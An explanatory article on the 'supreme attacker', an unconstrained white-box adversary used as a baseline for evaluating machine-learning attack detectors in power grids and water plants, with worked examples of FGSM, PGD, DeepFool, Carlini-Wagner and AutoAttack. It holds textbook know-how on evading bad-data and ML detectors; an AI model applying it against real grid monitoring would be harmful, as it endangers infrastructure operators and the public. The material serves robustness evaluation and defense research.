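# The supreme attacker: an unconstrained white-box adversary as the baseline for realistic attacks

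## What the supreme attacker is

A supreme attacker is an imagined adversary who knows everything about a machine-learning model and can change its inputs without obeying the physical laws that constrain a real attacker. Researchers use this adversary as a baseline. They compare the damage it does to a model with the damage a more realistic attacker does to the same model, and take the difference as an estimate of how much the real restrictions reduce the damage. The name comes from work on power grids and water treatment plants, where sensor readings depend on one another, as the readings of three ammeters at a junction do.

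### Three ammeters at a junction

One wire carries current into a junction and two wires carry it out. Meter 1 measures the incoming current, and Meters 2 and 3 measure the outgoing currents. By Kirchhoff's current law, the current flowing in equals the current flowing out, so Meter 1 must read the sum of the other two, for example 10 amperes when they read 6 and 4. If an attacker breaks into Meter 1 and makes it read 11, the operator can catch the fraud by adding the other two readings. An attacker who controls all three meters can pass this check by raising Meters 1 and 3 by one ampere each, because the new readings of 11, 6 and 5 still add up.

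Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, use three such meters to explain why methods for attacking image classifiers do not carry over to physical systems. A pixel can change without regard to its neighbours, but a meter reading cannot, because grid operators check the readings with a larger version of the same addition. This rule-based check, called bad-data detection, rejects readings inconsistent with the physical model of the grid. An attack on a power-system model therefore has to both mislead the model and get past this check (*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, 2026). When Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, altered readings on two simulated transmission grids without respecting the physics of power flow, the bad-data test flagged every altered row, including rows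 that had received only random noise.

But an attacker who knows the circuit can keep the sums right, so researchers have proposed a second defense, a machine-learning classifier. The classifier is a function f that takes the list of readings, x = (10, 6, 4), and returns a label, "normal" or "attack". Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce a loss, L(f(x), y), which is small when the output agrees with the correct label y and large when it does not. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the readings to increase the loss. To choose these changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the readings, which has one entry per meter, the rate at which the loss rises as that reading rises.

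Suppose the readings 10, 6 and 4 are false but consistent, the classifier correctly labels them "attack", and the gradient is (2, −1, 1). Suppose also that the attacker may change each reading by at most one ampere. This limit is called a perturbation budget. A norm measures the size of the change, and the norm here is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single reading.

An attacker who ignores Kirchhoff's law changes each reading as far as the budget allows in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, raising Meters 1 and 3 and lowering Meter 2. If the gradient stays about the same over this small change, the loss rises by 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The readings are now 11, 5 and 5, which violate Kirchhoff's law because 5 + 5 is not 11. The best change that obeys the law raises Meters 1 and 3 by one ampere and leaves Meter 2 alone, which increases the loss by only 2 + 1 = 3. The difference of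 one unit is a constraint gap, the gap between what the supreme attacker and a constrained attacker achieve on the same model and the same measure.

The gap can be understood geometrically. An attacker's feasible set is all the altered inputs that the attacker could really produce. If the budget is the only constraint, this set is a cube around the original readings. Kirchhoff's law restricts the set to a flat slice through the middle of the cube, and the corner that the free attacker chose is outside that slice.

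Altered readings that make the classifier output "normal" are an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. Much of the literature reserves the term for changes too small for a person to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue for a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The broader definition suits sensors better, because an attacker who wants to distort an operator's picture of the grid gains little from changes too small to affect it. Li and colleagues accordingly treat a large injected error as a mark of a good attack.

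### Goal, knowledge and capability

Calling an attacker strong is informative only if we know in what respect. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) models a rational adversary by its goal, its knowledge of the classifier and its ability to manipulate data, and derives the best attack strategy from these. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses much the same scheme, classifying attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. At the junction, the attacker's goal is to have false readings pass as normal. Capability covers which meters' readings the attacker can change, by how much, and under what physical rules. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the classifier and about the readings of meters outside their control.

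Researchers usually classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box, according to whether the attacker knows the model fully, partly or not at all, but the definitions vary between papers. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, found no agreed definition of the gray-box and black-box cases and wrote their own. In their scheme, a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, internal settings and training data, while a black-box attacker does not know the model but may still have some or all of its training data.

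Wang and colleagues then left white-box attacks out of their review of attack research because a real attacker rarely learns so much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by contrast, recommends that a defender assume the attacker knows how the defense works. A model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, but the converse does not hold. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues were asking which attacks are likely, while the 2019 guidance concerns what a defender can safely promise. The supreme attacker serves the second purpose, so using it as a baseline does not require believing that such an attacker will ever target a substation.

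### The name, and the constraints it removes

The term comes from *ConAML*, short for Constrained Adversarial Machine Learning, which Li and colleagues presented in June 2021 at ASIA CCS, a computer-security conference, after releasing it as a preprint. They had designed attacks that obey the rules of a physical system and tried them on detectors for a power grid and a water treatment plant. To show what the rules cost, they needed an attacker without any. They called this baseline a "supreme white-box attacker", gave it full access to the model and an existing gradient method, and let it ignore every constraint. *ConAML* lists three:

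- Knowledge: the attacker cannot see the model, which normally sits in a well-defended control center, and cannot see the readings of sensors that the attacker has not compromised. What remains is an alternative dataset, such as historical readings, on which to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one.
- Physics: the altered readings must satisfy the relations that the system imposes. Some are equalities, as at the junction. Others are inequalities, as in a water network where the flow through one meter must always exceed the combined flow through two others. Real systems tolerate some noise, so an attacker who satisfies the relations approximately can still pass.
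- Time: the attacker must finish computing the change within one sampling period, the interval between successive readings. For the traditional control systems of power grids, Li and colleagues put this at 2 to 4 seconds.

The physical constraint is the easiest to write down. Let δ be the change to the readings, and let the subscript C pick out the compromised sensors. When the physical relations are linear equalities, the constrained attacker's problem is

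maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to Φ(x_C + δ_C) = c, with δ = 0 at every other sensor.

Each row of the matrix Φ represents one physical relation, and c holds the constants. For the three ammeters, Φ is the single row (1, −1, −1) and c is zero. The supreme attacker pursues the same objective but does not have to satisfy the equation defined by Φ and c.

It is unclear whether the supreme attacker also discards the last condition and so may rewrite any sensor in the plant. Li and colleagues describe it as free of all constraints, which suggests that it may, but they also report its results separately for each number of compromised sensors, as they do for the other attackers, which suggests that its access is still limited. If it reaches more sensors than the constrained attacker, the gap between them reflects its extra access as well as its freedom from physical constraints.

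*ConAML* also uses "white-box" for an attacker who is not supreme. This attacker sees the model and all the readings, but may alter only the compromised sensors and must obey physical laws and time limits. The supreme attacker has the same knowledge without these constraints.

### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

Many papers describe something close to a supreme attacker with the word "unconstrained", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

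"Unconstrained" often means free from physical constraints, or from whatever relations hold among the inputs in a given field. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) write such relations as g(x) ≤ b, where g can be any differentiable function of the inputs. Their "unconstrained" attack drops these conditions but still looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests classifiers for phishing and network intrusion, also keeps its "unconstrained" changes within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. The changes are unconstrained in that they can produce impossible records, such as one whose packet count does not fit its byte count. At the junction, this attacker may break Kirchhoff's law but may not change a meter reading by more than one ampere.

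Elsewhere, "unconstrained" means that there is no perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues rank attackers by which inputs they can submit. The most restricted attacker starts from a given example and may change it only in ways no human could detect. The least restricted has an "unconstrained input" and may submit anything. Their example is a hostile recording played to a voice assistant when nobody is in the room to find the sound suspicious. The recording need not resemble ordinary speech or any other particular recording. Such an attacker could make Meter 1 report ten thousand amperes.

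The third usage concerns control of the input features, the individual numbers that the model receives. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) calls an attacker unconstrained if they can manipulate all n features, and constrained if they can manipulate only k of them. One of the paper's datasets, from a water distribution system, has 82 sensors, so the difference is large in practice. The paper's "unconstrained white box" attacker is not quite a supreme attacker, because the attacks still have to run in real time. An attacker who controls every meter at the junction must also still satisfy Kirchhoff's law, but has enough meters to do so.

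An attacker can be free in any one of these respects and restricted in the others. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) uses separate notation for two of them. It requires an adversarial example to lie within a ball around the original input (the budget) and within the set of inputs that the domain permits. From here on, "unconstrained" alone means free of physical constraints. An unconstrained attacker may still have a budget or control only some features, so both limits need to be stated for each case.

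The supreme attacker breaks physical constraints so that it can follow the classifier's gradient in any direction. Breaking the constraints does not by itself make an attack strong. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses the term "unconstrained perturbation models" for additive noise, crude scaling and random outliers on power-grid data. These perturbations are not limited by the physics of the grid, but they also use no information about the classifier.

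### Other names for the same baseline

The phrase "supreme attacker" is rare outside *ConAML*, but the practice is common. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "feature-space worst cases" and "feature-space stress bounds". Feature space is the space of numbers that the model receives, as opposed to the wires, files or web pages behind them. An attack that works there may not correspond to anything an attacker could build. *CaFA* (2025), a method for attacking models of tabular data, starts from the observation that this happens often. Hoque and colleagues worked in feature space partly because their main dataset does not record how the grid is connected, so they had no physical equations to impose. They let the attacker shift each feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation and stated that the results were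 not feasible manipulations of a grid. Like the supreme attacker, their attackers ignored physical constraints, but they knew less about the model. They had to query the detector or use a surrogate because it was a random forest, which has no gradient to follow.

Islam and Shihavuddin likewise call the capability they give their attackers deliberately abstract. The attackers shift 128 measurement channels together, even though some, such as relay status flags, take only whole values. The paper describes two of the attackers' powers, querying the detector and tailoring a bounded change to each input, as testing tools that set an upper bound on what a deployed attacker could do.

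*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, describes a similar, older concept, the "perfect-knowledge white-box attack", and recommends it for worst-case evaluation. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) likewise uses it as a reference point for judging less pessimistic scenarios. But perfect knowledge removes only one of *ConAML*'s three constraints. The Flash study separately specifies which modifications the application allows, so an attacker who knows every parameter of the detector is still limited to those modifications.

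## How an unconstrained white-box attack is computed

An attacker with full access to a model can compute the gradient of its loss directly, and the methods below differ in how they use that gradient. Researchers developed the main methods on image classifiers between 2014 and 2020 and still rely on them. Li and colleagues used one of the simplest for their supreme attacker, so we need to know how the stronger ones differ.

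### A detector simple enough to solve by hand

Suppose a detector computes the score 3a + 4b + c from two sensor readings, a and b, and a constant c that the attacker cannot change. The alarm sounds while the score is above 0, and the score is currently 2. No physical law relates a to b, so the attacker can change each reading freely and only has to lower the score by 2.

The size of the change needed depends on the norm used to measure it. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists the usual choices besides ℓ∞: ℓ0 counts the features that changed, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and ℓ2 is the Euclidean distance.

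We start with Euclidean distance. The weights (3, 4) form a vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so moving the readings a distance d lowers the score by at most 5d. To lower the score by 2, the attacker has to move them at least 2/5 = 0.4. The nearest evading input is exactly that far away, and the attacker reaches it by moving directly against the weights. This lowers a by 0.24 and b by 0.32, which reduces the score by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2.

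Now suppose the attacker may change each reading by at most e. The best move is to lower both readings by the full e, which lowers the score by 3e + 4e = 7e. With e = 0.2, the score only falls to 0.6, so no attack within that limit can stop the alarm. To stop it, the attacker needs e to be at least 2/7, about 0.286.

| What the attacker keeps small | Change to a | Change to b | Least that stops the alarm |
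|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | −0.286 | −0.286 | 0.286 |
| Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | −0.24 | −0.32 | 0.4 |
| Number of readings changed (ℓ0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1 reading |

An attacker who has to break into meters one at a time may care most about the last row. Most of the literature uses ℓ∞ or ℓ2 because it grew out of work on images, where the attacker can change every pixel.

### Why "unconstrained" still needs a budget or a second goal

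All three rows assume the attacker wants to keep the change small in some way. Without that assumption the problem is trivial, because the attacker can overwrite a and b with readings from a quiet afternoon that the detector has already labelled "normal". This works against any detector that ever outputs "normal", however good, so we learn nothing about the detector from the attack's success. Overwriting the readings also removes the false data meant to mislead the operator, which defeats the attacker's purpose.

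The same thing happens with images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into a uniform gray square. No classifier can label that square correctly for every picture it might have come from. Yet an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack used in that test was too weak for the result to be trusted.

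A second goal can replace a budget. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, describe "unrestricted" attacks, in which the attacker may replace the whole image as long as the new one means the same thing to a human viewer. Similarly, altered malware must still do its damage, and altered power grid readings must still mislead the operator.

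In *ConAML*'s power-grid attacks, the attacker starts with false readings and changes them further to get them past the classifier. The loss the attacker maximizes has no term for keeping the original error large, so Li and colleagues' preference for large injected errors affects how they score an attack but not how they compute it.

Chen and Liu sort attacks into three mathematical forms. Let δ be the change to the input x, and let g be a function that is small when the attack succeeds, such as the negative of the classifier's loss.

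- Minimum distance: minimize ‖δ‖, subject to the model changing its answer.
- Penalty: minimize ‖δ‖ + λ·g(x + δ), where λ sets how much success matters compared with size.
- Budget: minimize g(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ e.

Each form limits the change in some way. The minimum distance also determines whether an ideal attacker can succeed at each budget e. If the nearest evading input is at a Euclidean distance of 0.4, an ideal attacker with a budget of 0.5 succeeds and one with a budget of 0.3 fails.

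### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the cheapest of the budget attacks, because it needs only one gradient. The attacker who ignored Kirchhoff's law at the junction was using it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as if it were linear near the input:

x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

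In the two-reading detector, the loss for the correct label, "attack", rises as the score falls, so both gradient entries are negative. FGSM subtracts e from each reading and lowers the score by 7e, the largest possible drop. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is likewise exact for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like this one into a probability.

The same arithmetic explains why changes too small to see can have a large effect. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by e·m·n. The detector above has two readings with an average weight of 3.5, so a budget of 0.001 moves its score by 0.007. With a thousand readings of the same average weight, that budget would move the score by 3.5.

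Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25 per pixel, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, did little better, misclassifying 89.4% of the altered images at the same budget with an average confidence of 97.6%. Mądry and colleagues later found that FGSM reduced a different MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

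FGSM fails when the loss curves, because the gradient at the starting point may not be a useful guide to the far side of the budget, and a full-sized step can jump over the region where the model is wrong. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found that on some datasets FGSM left some images correctly classified even with a very large e. The weakness is easier to see when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) picked the wrong label at random and let FGSM use whatever budget it needed. It succeeded on 42% of MNIST digits and only 2% of images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They note that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change.

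The fast gradient value method, or FGV, drops the sign and uses the raw gradient, multiplied by a scale factor s:

x′ = x + s · ∇ₓL(f(x), y)

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) proposed FGV in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, arguing that features with larger gradients should change more. To find the step size s, they lengthened the step along the gradient until the label changed, then searched back for the shortest step that still changed it. The changes were concentrated on parts of the image, whereas FGSM spread them over nearly all of it, including the background. Individual pixels changed more than under FGSM, but the images scored better on a measure of similarity based on human vision. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also notes that FGV puts no limit on individual pixels and can produce larger local differences.

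Whether FGV or FGSM works better depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. On the two-reading detector, the raw gradient points straight at the nearest evading input, so FGV reaches it after a distance of 0.4. FGV does worse than FGSM when the budget limits the change to each reading. If the attacker scales the FGV step so that b changes by e, then a changes by only 0.75e, and the score falls by 6.25e instead of 7e. With e = 0.3, FGSM lowers the score to −0.1 and the alarm stops, while FGV lowers it only to 0.125 and the alarm keeps sounding. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, states the general rule that a step suited to ℓ∞ takes the sign of the gradient, one suited to ℓ2 divides the gradient by its length, and one suited to ℓ0 changes only the feature with the largest entry.

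The supreme attacker in *ConAML* uses FGV. Li and colleagues cite Rozsa and colleagues' paper for the algorithm, and they also use a raw-gradient step in their own constrained attacks. That step computes the gradient, sets the entries for uncompromised sensors to zero, and scales the rest so that the largest change equals a fixed size.

With many sensors, this scaling can make the attack much weaker. For example, suppose a linear detector has one reading of weight 10 and 99 readings of weight 1, and no reading may change by more than e. FGSM moves the score by 109e, but the scaled raw gradient moves it by only 19.9e, because the heavy reading changes by e while each of the others changes by only 0.1e. *ConAML* sets no such limit, so larger or repeated steps can make up the difference. Its detectors classified about 97% to 98% of readings correctly before the attack, but caught none of the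 supreme attacker's false readings in any of the six test cases. Because the detection rate was already 0%, the experiment could not have shown whether a better algorithm would have done more damage.

### Many small steps

The obvious repair for FGSM is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and for an ℓ∞ budget each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

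Here α is the step size, usually well below e, and Π is a projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For a per-feature budget, the projection clips each feature to within e of its original value. For a Euclidean budget, it scales the total change down to length e if it is longer.

Suppose the loss rises until one reading has increased by 0.2, then falls. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM jumps to 0.3 and misses the peak, while PGD with steps of 0.05 climbs to 0.2 and stays near it. On the linear detector, PGD gains nothing over FGSM. The gradient is the same everywhere, so three steps of 0.1 lead to the same corner as one step of 0.3.

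PGD lowers the accuracy of defended networks much more than FGSM does. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to attack networks and to harden them through adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, their hardened network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A defender who tested only with FGSM would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Undefended networks are much easier to attack, and Sheatsley and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as three small steps cut the accuracy of leading ImageNet models to about 2%.

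Each step goes uphill, so PGD can stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though a higher maximum exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many maxima that were far apart, but the loss at those maxima was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that an isolated and much higher maximum could exist where gradient methods have trouble finding it.

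Random restarts still help the attack. On their hardened MNIST network, accuracy fell from 93.2% after one run of 40 steps to 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps each.

Li and colleagues decided against using PGD directly for their constrained attacks because neural networks are not convex, meaning the loss surface can have many separate peaks and valleys. This is a weak reason, because although non-convexity removes PGD's guarantee of finding the best point, the raw-gradient search they used instead has no such guarantee either. Mądry and colleagues' restarts also suggest that PGD does well without it.

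Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute other practical problems with PGD to two of its usual settings, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The step size strongly affects the result, and the attacker has to guess it. The loss also tends to level off after a few iterations, so a long run doesn't prove that the attack was strong. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for training classifiers. When a model gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more robust than it is.

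### Looking for the smallest change

Minimum-distance attacks drop the fixed budget and ask how far away the nearest error is. For a linear detector with score f(x), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the answer in closed form, with w as the vector of weights:

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

With f = 2 and w = (3, 4), this gives −(2/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32), the change of length 0.4 found earlier.

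A neural network is roughly linear over short distances, and their algorithm, DeepFool, uses this. It replaces w with the gradient of the score at the current point, moves to where the linear approximation reaches zero, recomputes the gradient there and repeats until the label changes. The moves often end exactly on the boundary between two labels, so the algorithm increases the total change by 2% to cross it. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to each rival class at every step and moves toward the closest.

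DeepFool finds very small changes. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.19% of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7% for FGSM with a budget large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image, ten times as long as FGSM.

DeepFool is greedy, meaning it takes the move that looks best at each step and never goes back. An early move toward the wrong part of the boundary can leave it with a larger change than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it may not find the smallest change, but believe it usually comes close.

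Carlini and Wagner's attack searches harder, using the penalty form. For an attacker who wants the label t, its ℓ2 version solves

minimize ‖δ‖² + λ · max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), 0)

The Zᵢ are logits, the raw scores that the network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. The second term measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit of any other class. Once the target's logit is at least that high, the term is zero and the objective depends only on the size of the change.

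For the two-reading detector, λ determines whether the attack reaches the boundary. The attacker minimizes ‖δ‖² + λ · max(score, 0). If the attacker moves a distance d straight toward the boundary, the score is 2 − 5d, and d² + λ(2 − 5d) is smallest at d = 2.5λ. With λ = 0.1, the attacker stops after 0.25, where the score is 0.75 and the alarm is still on. With λ = 0.16, the attacker moves exactly 0.4 and the alarm stops. Any larger λ gives the same answer here because the penalty is zero once the attacker reaches the boundary.

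The choice of λ matters more for neural networks. If λ is too small, the attack rarely succeeds. If it is too large, the first steps move the input toward the target label without regard to distance, and the search ends further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest λ that works. When they compared versions of their attack, they allowed 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, whereas FGSM takes only one step in total.

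They also had to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can interfere with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. They avoided the problem by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimizing over w.

The choice of loss mattered more than this. They tried seven, and the best produced changes about three times smaller than the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly used. The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image and grows rapidly further out, so no single λ works for the whole search.

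The attack can still get stuck in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner start it from several random points near the original image. On undefended models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it succeeded on every image they tried, even when the target was the wrong label that was hardest to reach. Their ℓ0 and ℓ2 versions needed changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier attacks. On ImageNet, their ℓ∞ version could produce any chosen label by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. No attack took more than a few minutes per input, but that could still be too slow to meet *ConAML*'s time constraint, which the supreme attacker ignores.

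### Running several attacks together

These methods can fail for different reasons, so a tester who runs only one may wrongly conclude that the model is robust when that attack fails. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. It has no settings to tune, which matters because defenders had often tested their own models with badly tuned attacks.

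Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with a step of 2e, twice the budget, and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step and restart from the best point found so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

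DLR = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Z_y is the logit of the correct class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot weaken the attack just by being more confident. The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-distance method related to DeepFool. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop it.

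Croce and Hein applied this ensemble to 49 published models whose outputs involved no randomness. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the model's developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. On one MNIST defense, accuracy fell from the reported 64.25% to zero.

Nearly all of the most robust models used some form of adversarial training. The next table gives the most robust model Croce and Hein tested on each dataset, with the ℓ∞ budget as a fraction of the full pixel range. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

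| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 59.23% | 28.42% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% |

These figures describe the state of defense in 2020, not today, and the ImageNet row covers only one model. Progress was uneven across datasets. Defenders had nearly solved the problem for handwritten digits at this budget, while the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassified two in five images after changes of at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

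Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. It would also need changes to test a sensor-data detector that outputs only "normal" or "attack". The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version that AutoAttack runs needs at least four and tries nine wrong labels in turn. Such a detector has only one wrong label for each input, so a tester would have to substitute another loss, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

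We also cannot assume that the best attack on photographs is the best attack on meter readings. Sheatsley and colleagues split known attacks into losses, norms, optimizers and other components, then recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran them on seven datasets, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Which attack did best depended heavily on the kind of data, on the norm and computation they counted against the attacker, and on whether the model had been adversarially trained.

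To compare the attacks, they defined a Pareto Ensemble Attack, which takes the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks achieved at each budget. They describe it as an upper bound on attack performance, but it bounds only the attacks they ran. An untried attack could do better.

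## Why the best unconstrained attack bounds every constrained one

Removing a restriction never takes an option away from an attacker, which is why the supreme attacker can serve as a baseline. Let F be the constrained attacker's feasible set and S the supreme attacker's, and suppose that every input in F is also in S. Then

max over x′ in S of L(f(x′), y) ≥ max over x′ in F of L(f(x′), y).

To prove this, let x* be the input in F with the largest loss. Since x* is also in S, the largest loss in S is at least the loss at x*. At the junction, the attacker who obeyed Kirchhoff's law raised the loss by 3. The attacker who ignored the law could have made the same change, but had another available that raised the loss by 4.

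A similar bound holds for attacks that look for the smallest change that evades the detector. The nearest evading input in F is also in S, so the nearest evading input in S is at least as close. If the supreme attacker cannot evade the detector within some budget, then no constrained attacker with that budget can either. But the supreme attacker's success does not imply that a constrained attacker can succeed, because the evading input may break a physical law, and there may be no input within the budget that obeys physical laws and also evades the detector.

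Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, prove a version of this for software, where the attacker has to alter a working program and not just the list of features a classifier extracts from it. They show that a program can be edited to evade the classifier only if some change to its list of features would also evade it. Each edit changes the features by some amount, so if a sequence of edits evades the classifier, the sum of those amounts is a change to the list of features that evades it too.

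They also prove that the converse holds if, for every permitted change to the features, the attacker knows a real edit that produces exactly that change. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Android apps don't meet it because code that adds one feature usually adds others, and these side effects can move the classifier's score in either direction.

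### The cost of a constraint depends on its direction

The proof shows that a constraint cannot help attackers, but it doesn't measure how much a constraint hinders them. The earlier detector computes the score 3a + 4b + c, currently 2, and sounds the alarm while the score is above 0. When no physical law constrained the attacker, the nearest input that evaded the detector was a Euclidean distance of 0.4 away.

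Now suppose a law forces the changes to a and b to sum to zero. If the attacker raises a by t, b must fall by t, and the score changes by 3t − 4t = −t. To lower the score by 2, the attacker needs t = 2. That change has length √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, about seven times the length needed without the constraint.

Suppose instead that the law requires the two changes to be equal. Lowering both readings by t lowers the score by 7t, so t = 2/7 is enough. The length of the change is then about 0.404, which is 1% longer than the attacker would need without the law.

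| Rule for the changes | Smallest Euclidean change that stops the alarm | Smallest budget per reading (ℓ∞) that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.286 |
| Must be equal | 0.404 | 0.286 |
| Must sum to zero | 2.83 | 2 |

Each law is a single linear equation that leaves the attacker one direction to move in. If that direction is at an angle θ to the gradient, the smallest Euclidean change is 0.4 / cos θ. The angle is about 8° when the changes must be equal and about 82° when they must sum to zero.

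At 90° the attack becomes impossible. If a law required 3 times the change in a plus 4 times the change in b to equal zero, the score would stay at 2 whatever the attacker did. Li and colleagues prove that, in practical scenarios, an attacker can always find some change that satisfies the linear equalities of a physical system, but such a change need not raise the loss. With several laws, the attacker projects the gradient onto the set of permitted changes. On a linear detector, the Euclidean length of the smallest successful change is then the score divided by the length of the projected gradient.

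*ConAML* gives an example that falls between the two laws above. The loss is 2x² + 2y², and the readings start at (0.4, 1.2) and must stay on the line 2x + y = 2. The gradient at the starting point is (1.6, 4.8), at 45° to the line, so a small step along the line raises the loss about 71% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

How much a physical law limits the attacker also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the unconstrained attacker already lowers both readings by the same amount, so a law requiring equal changes does not weaken the attack. And because a neural network's gradient points in different directions at different inputs, the same law can weaken the attack at one moment and have no effect at the next. The number of physical laws a system obeys is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they give.

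### An optimal attacker can ignore information

The supreme attacker has more knowledge as well as more freedom, and a similar argument applies to knowledge. An attacker who gains information can still follow any plan that was available without it, so the best plan cannot get worse. For example, someone who holds a copy of the model can carry out any black-box attack by sending the attack's queries to the copy.

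Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, turn this into a formal ordering. They represent each kind of information as an oracle, a source that the attacker can query. One oracle dominates another if the attacker can compute the second oracle's answers from the first's with an efficient algorithm, meaning one that runs in polynomial time. Their proofs establish three rankings for information about the model:

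- The parameters dominate the combination of architecture and scores, because the attacker can run the model and read off any score. The reverse fails because, for a nonlinear model, infinitely many settings of the parameters can fit any finite list of scores.
- Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. The reverse fails because two models can give every input the same label and still differ in one score.
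- The exact architecture dominates a list of candidate architectures that contains it.

The two-reading detector is an exception to the first reversal. It is linear, so three well-chosen queries give three equations, which the attacker can solve for the weights 3 and 4 and the constant c.

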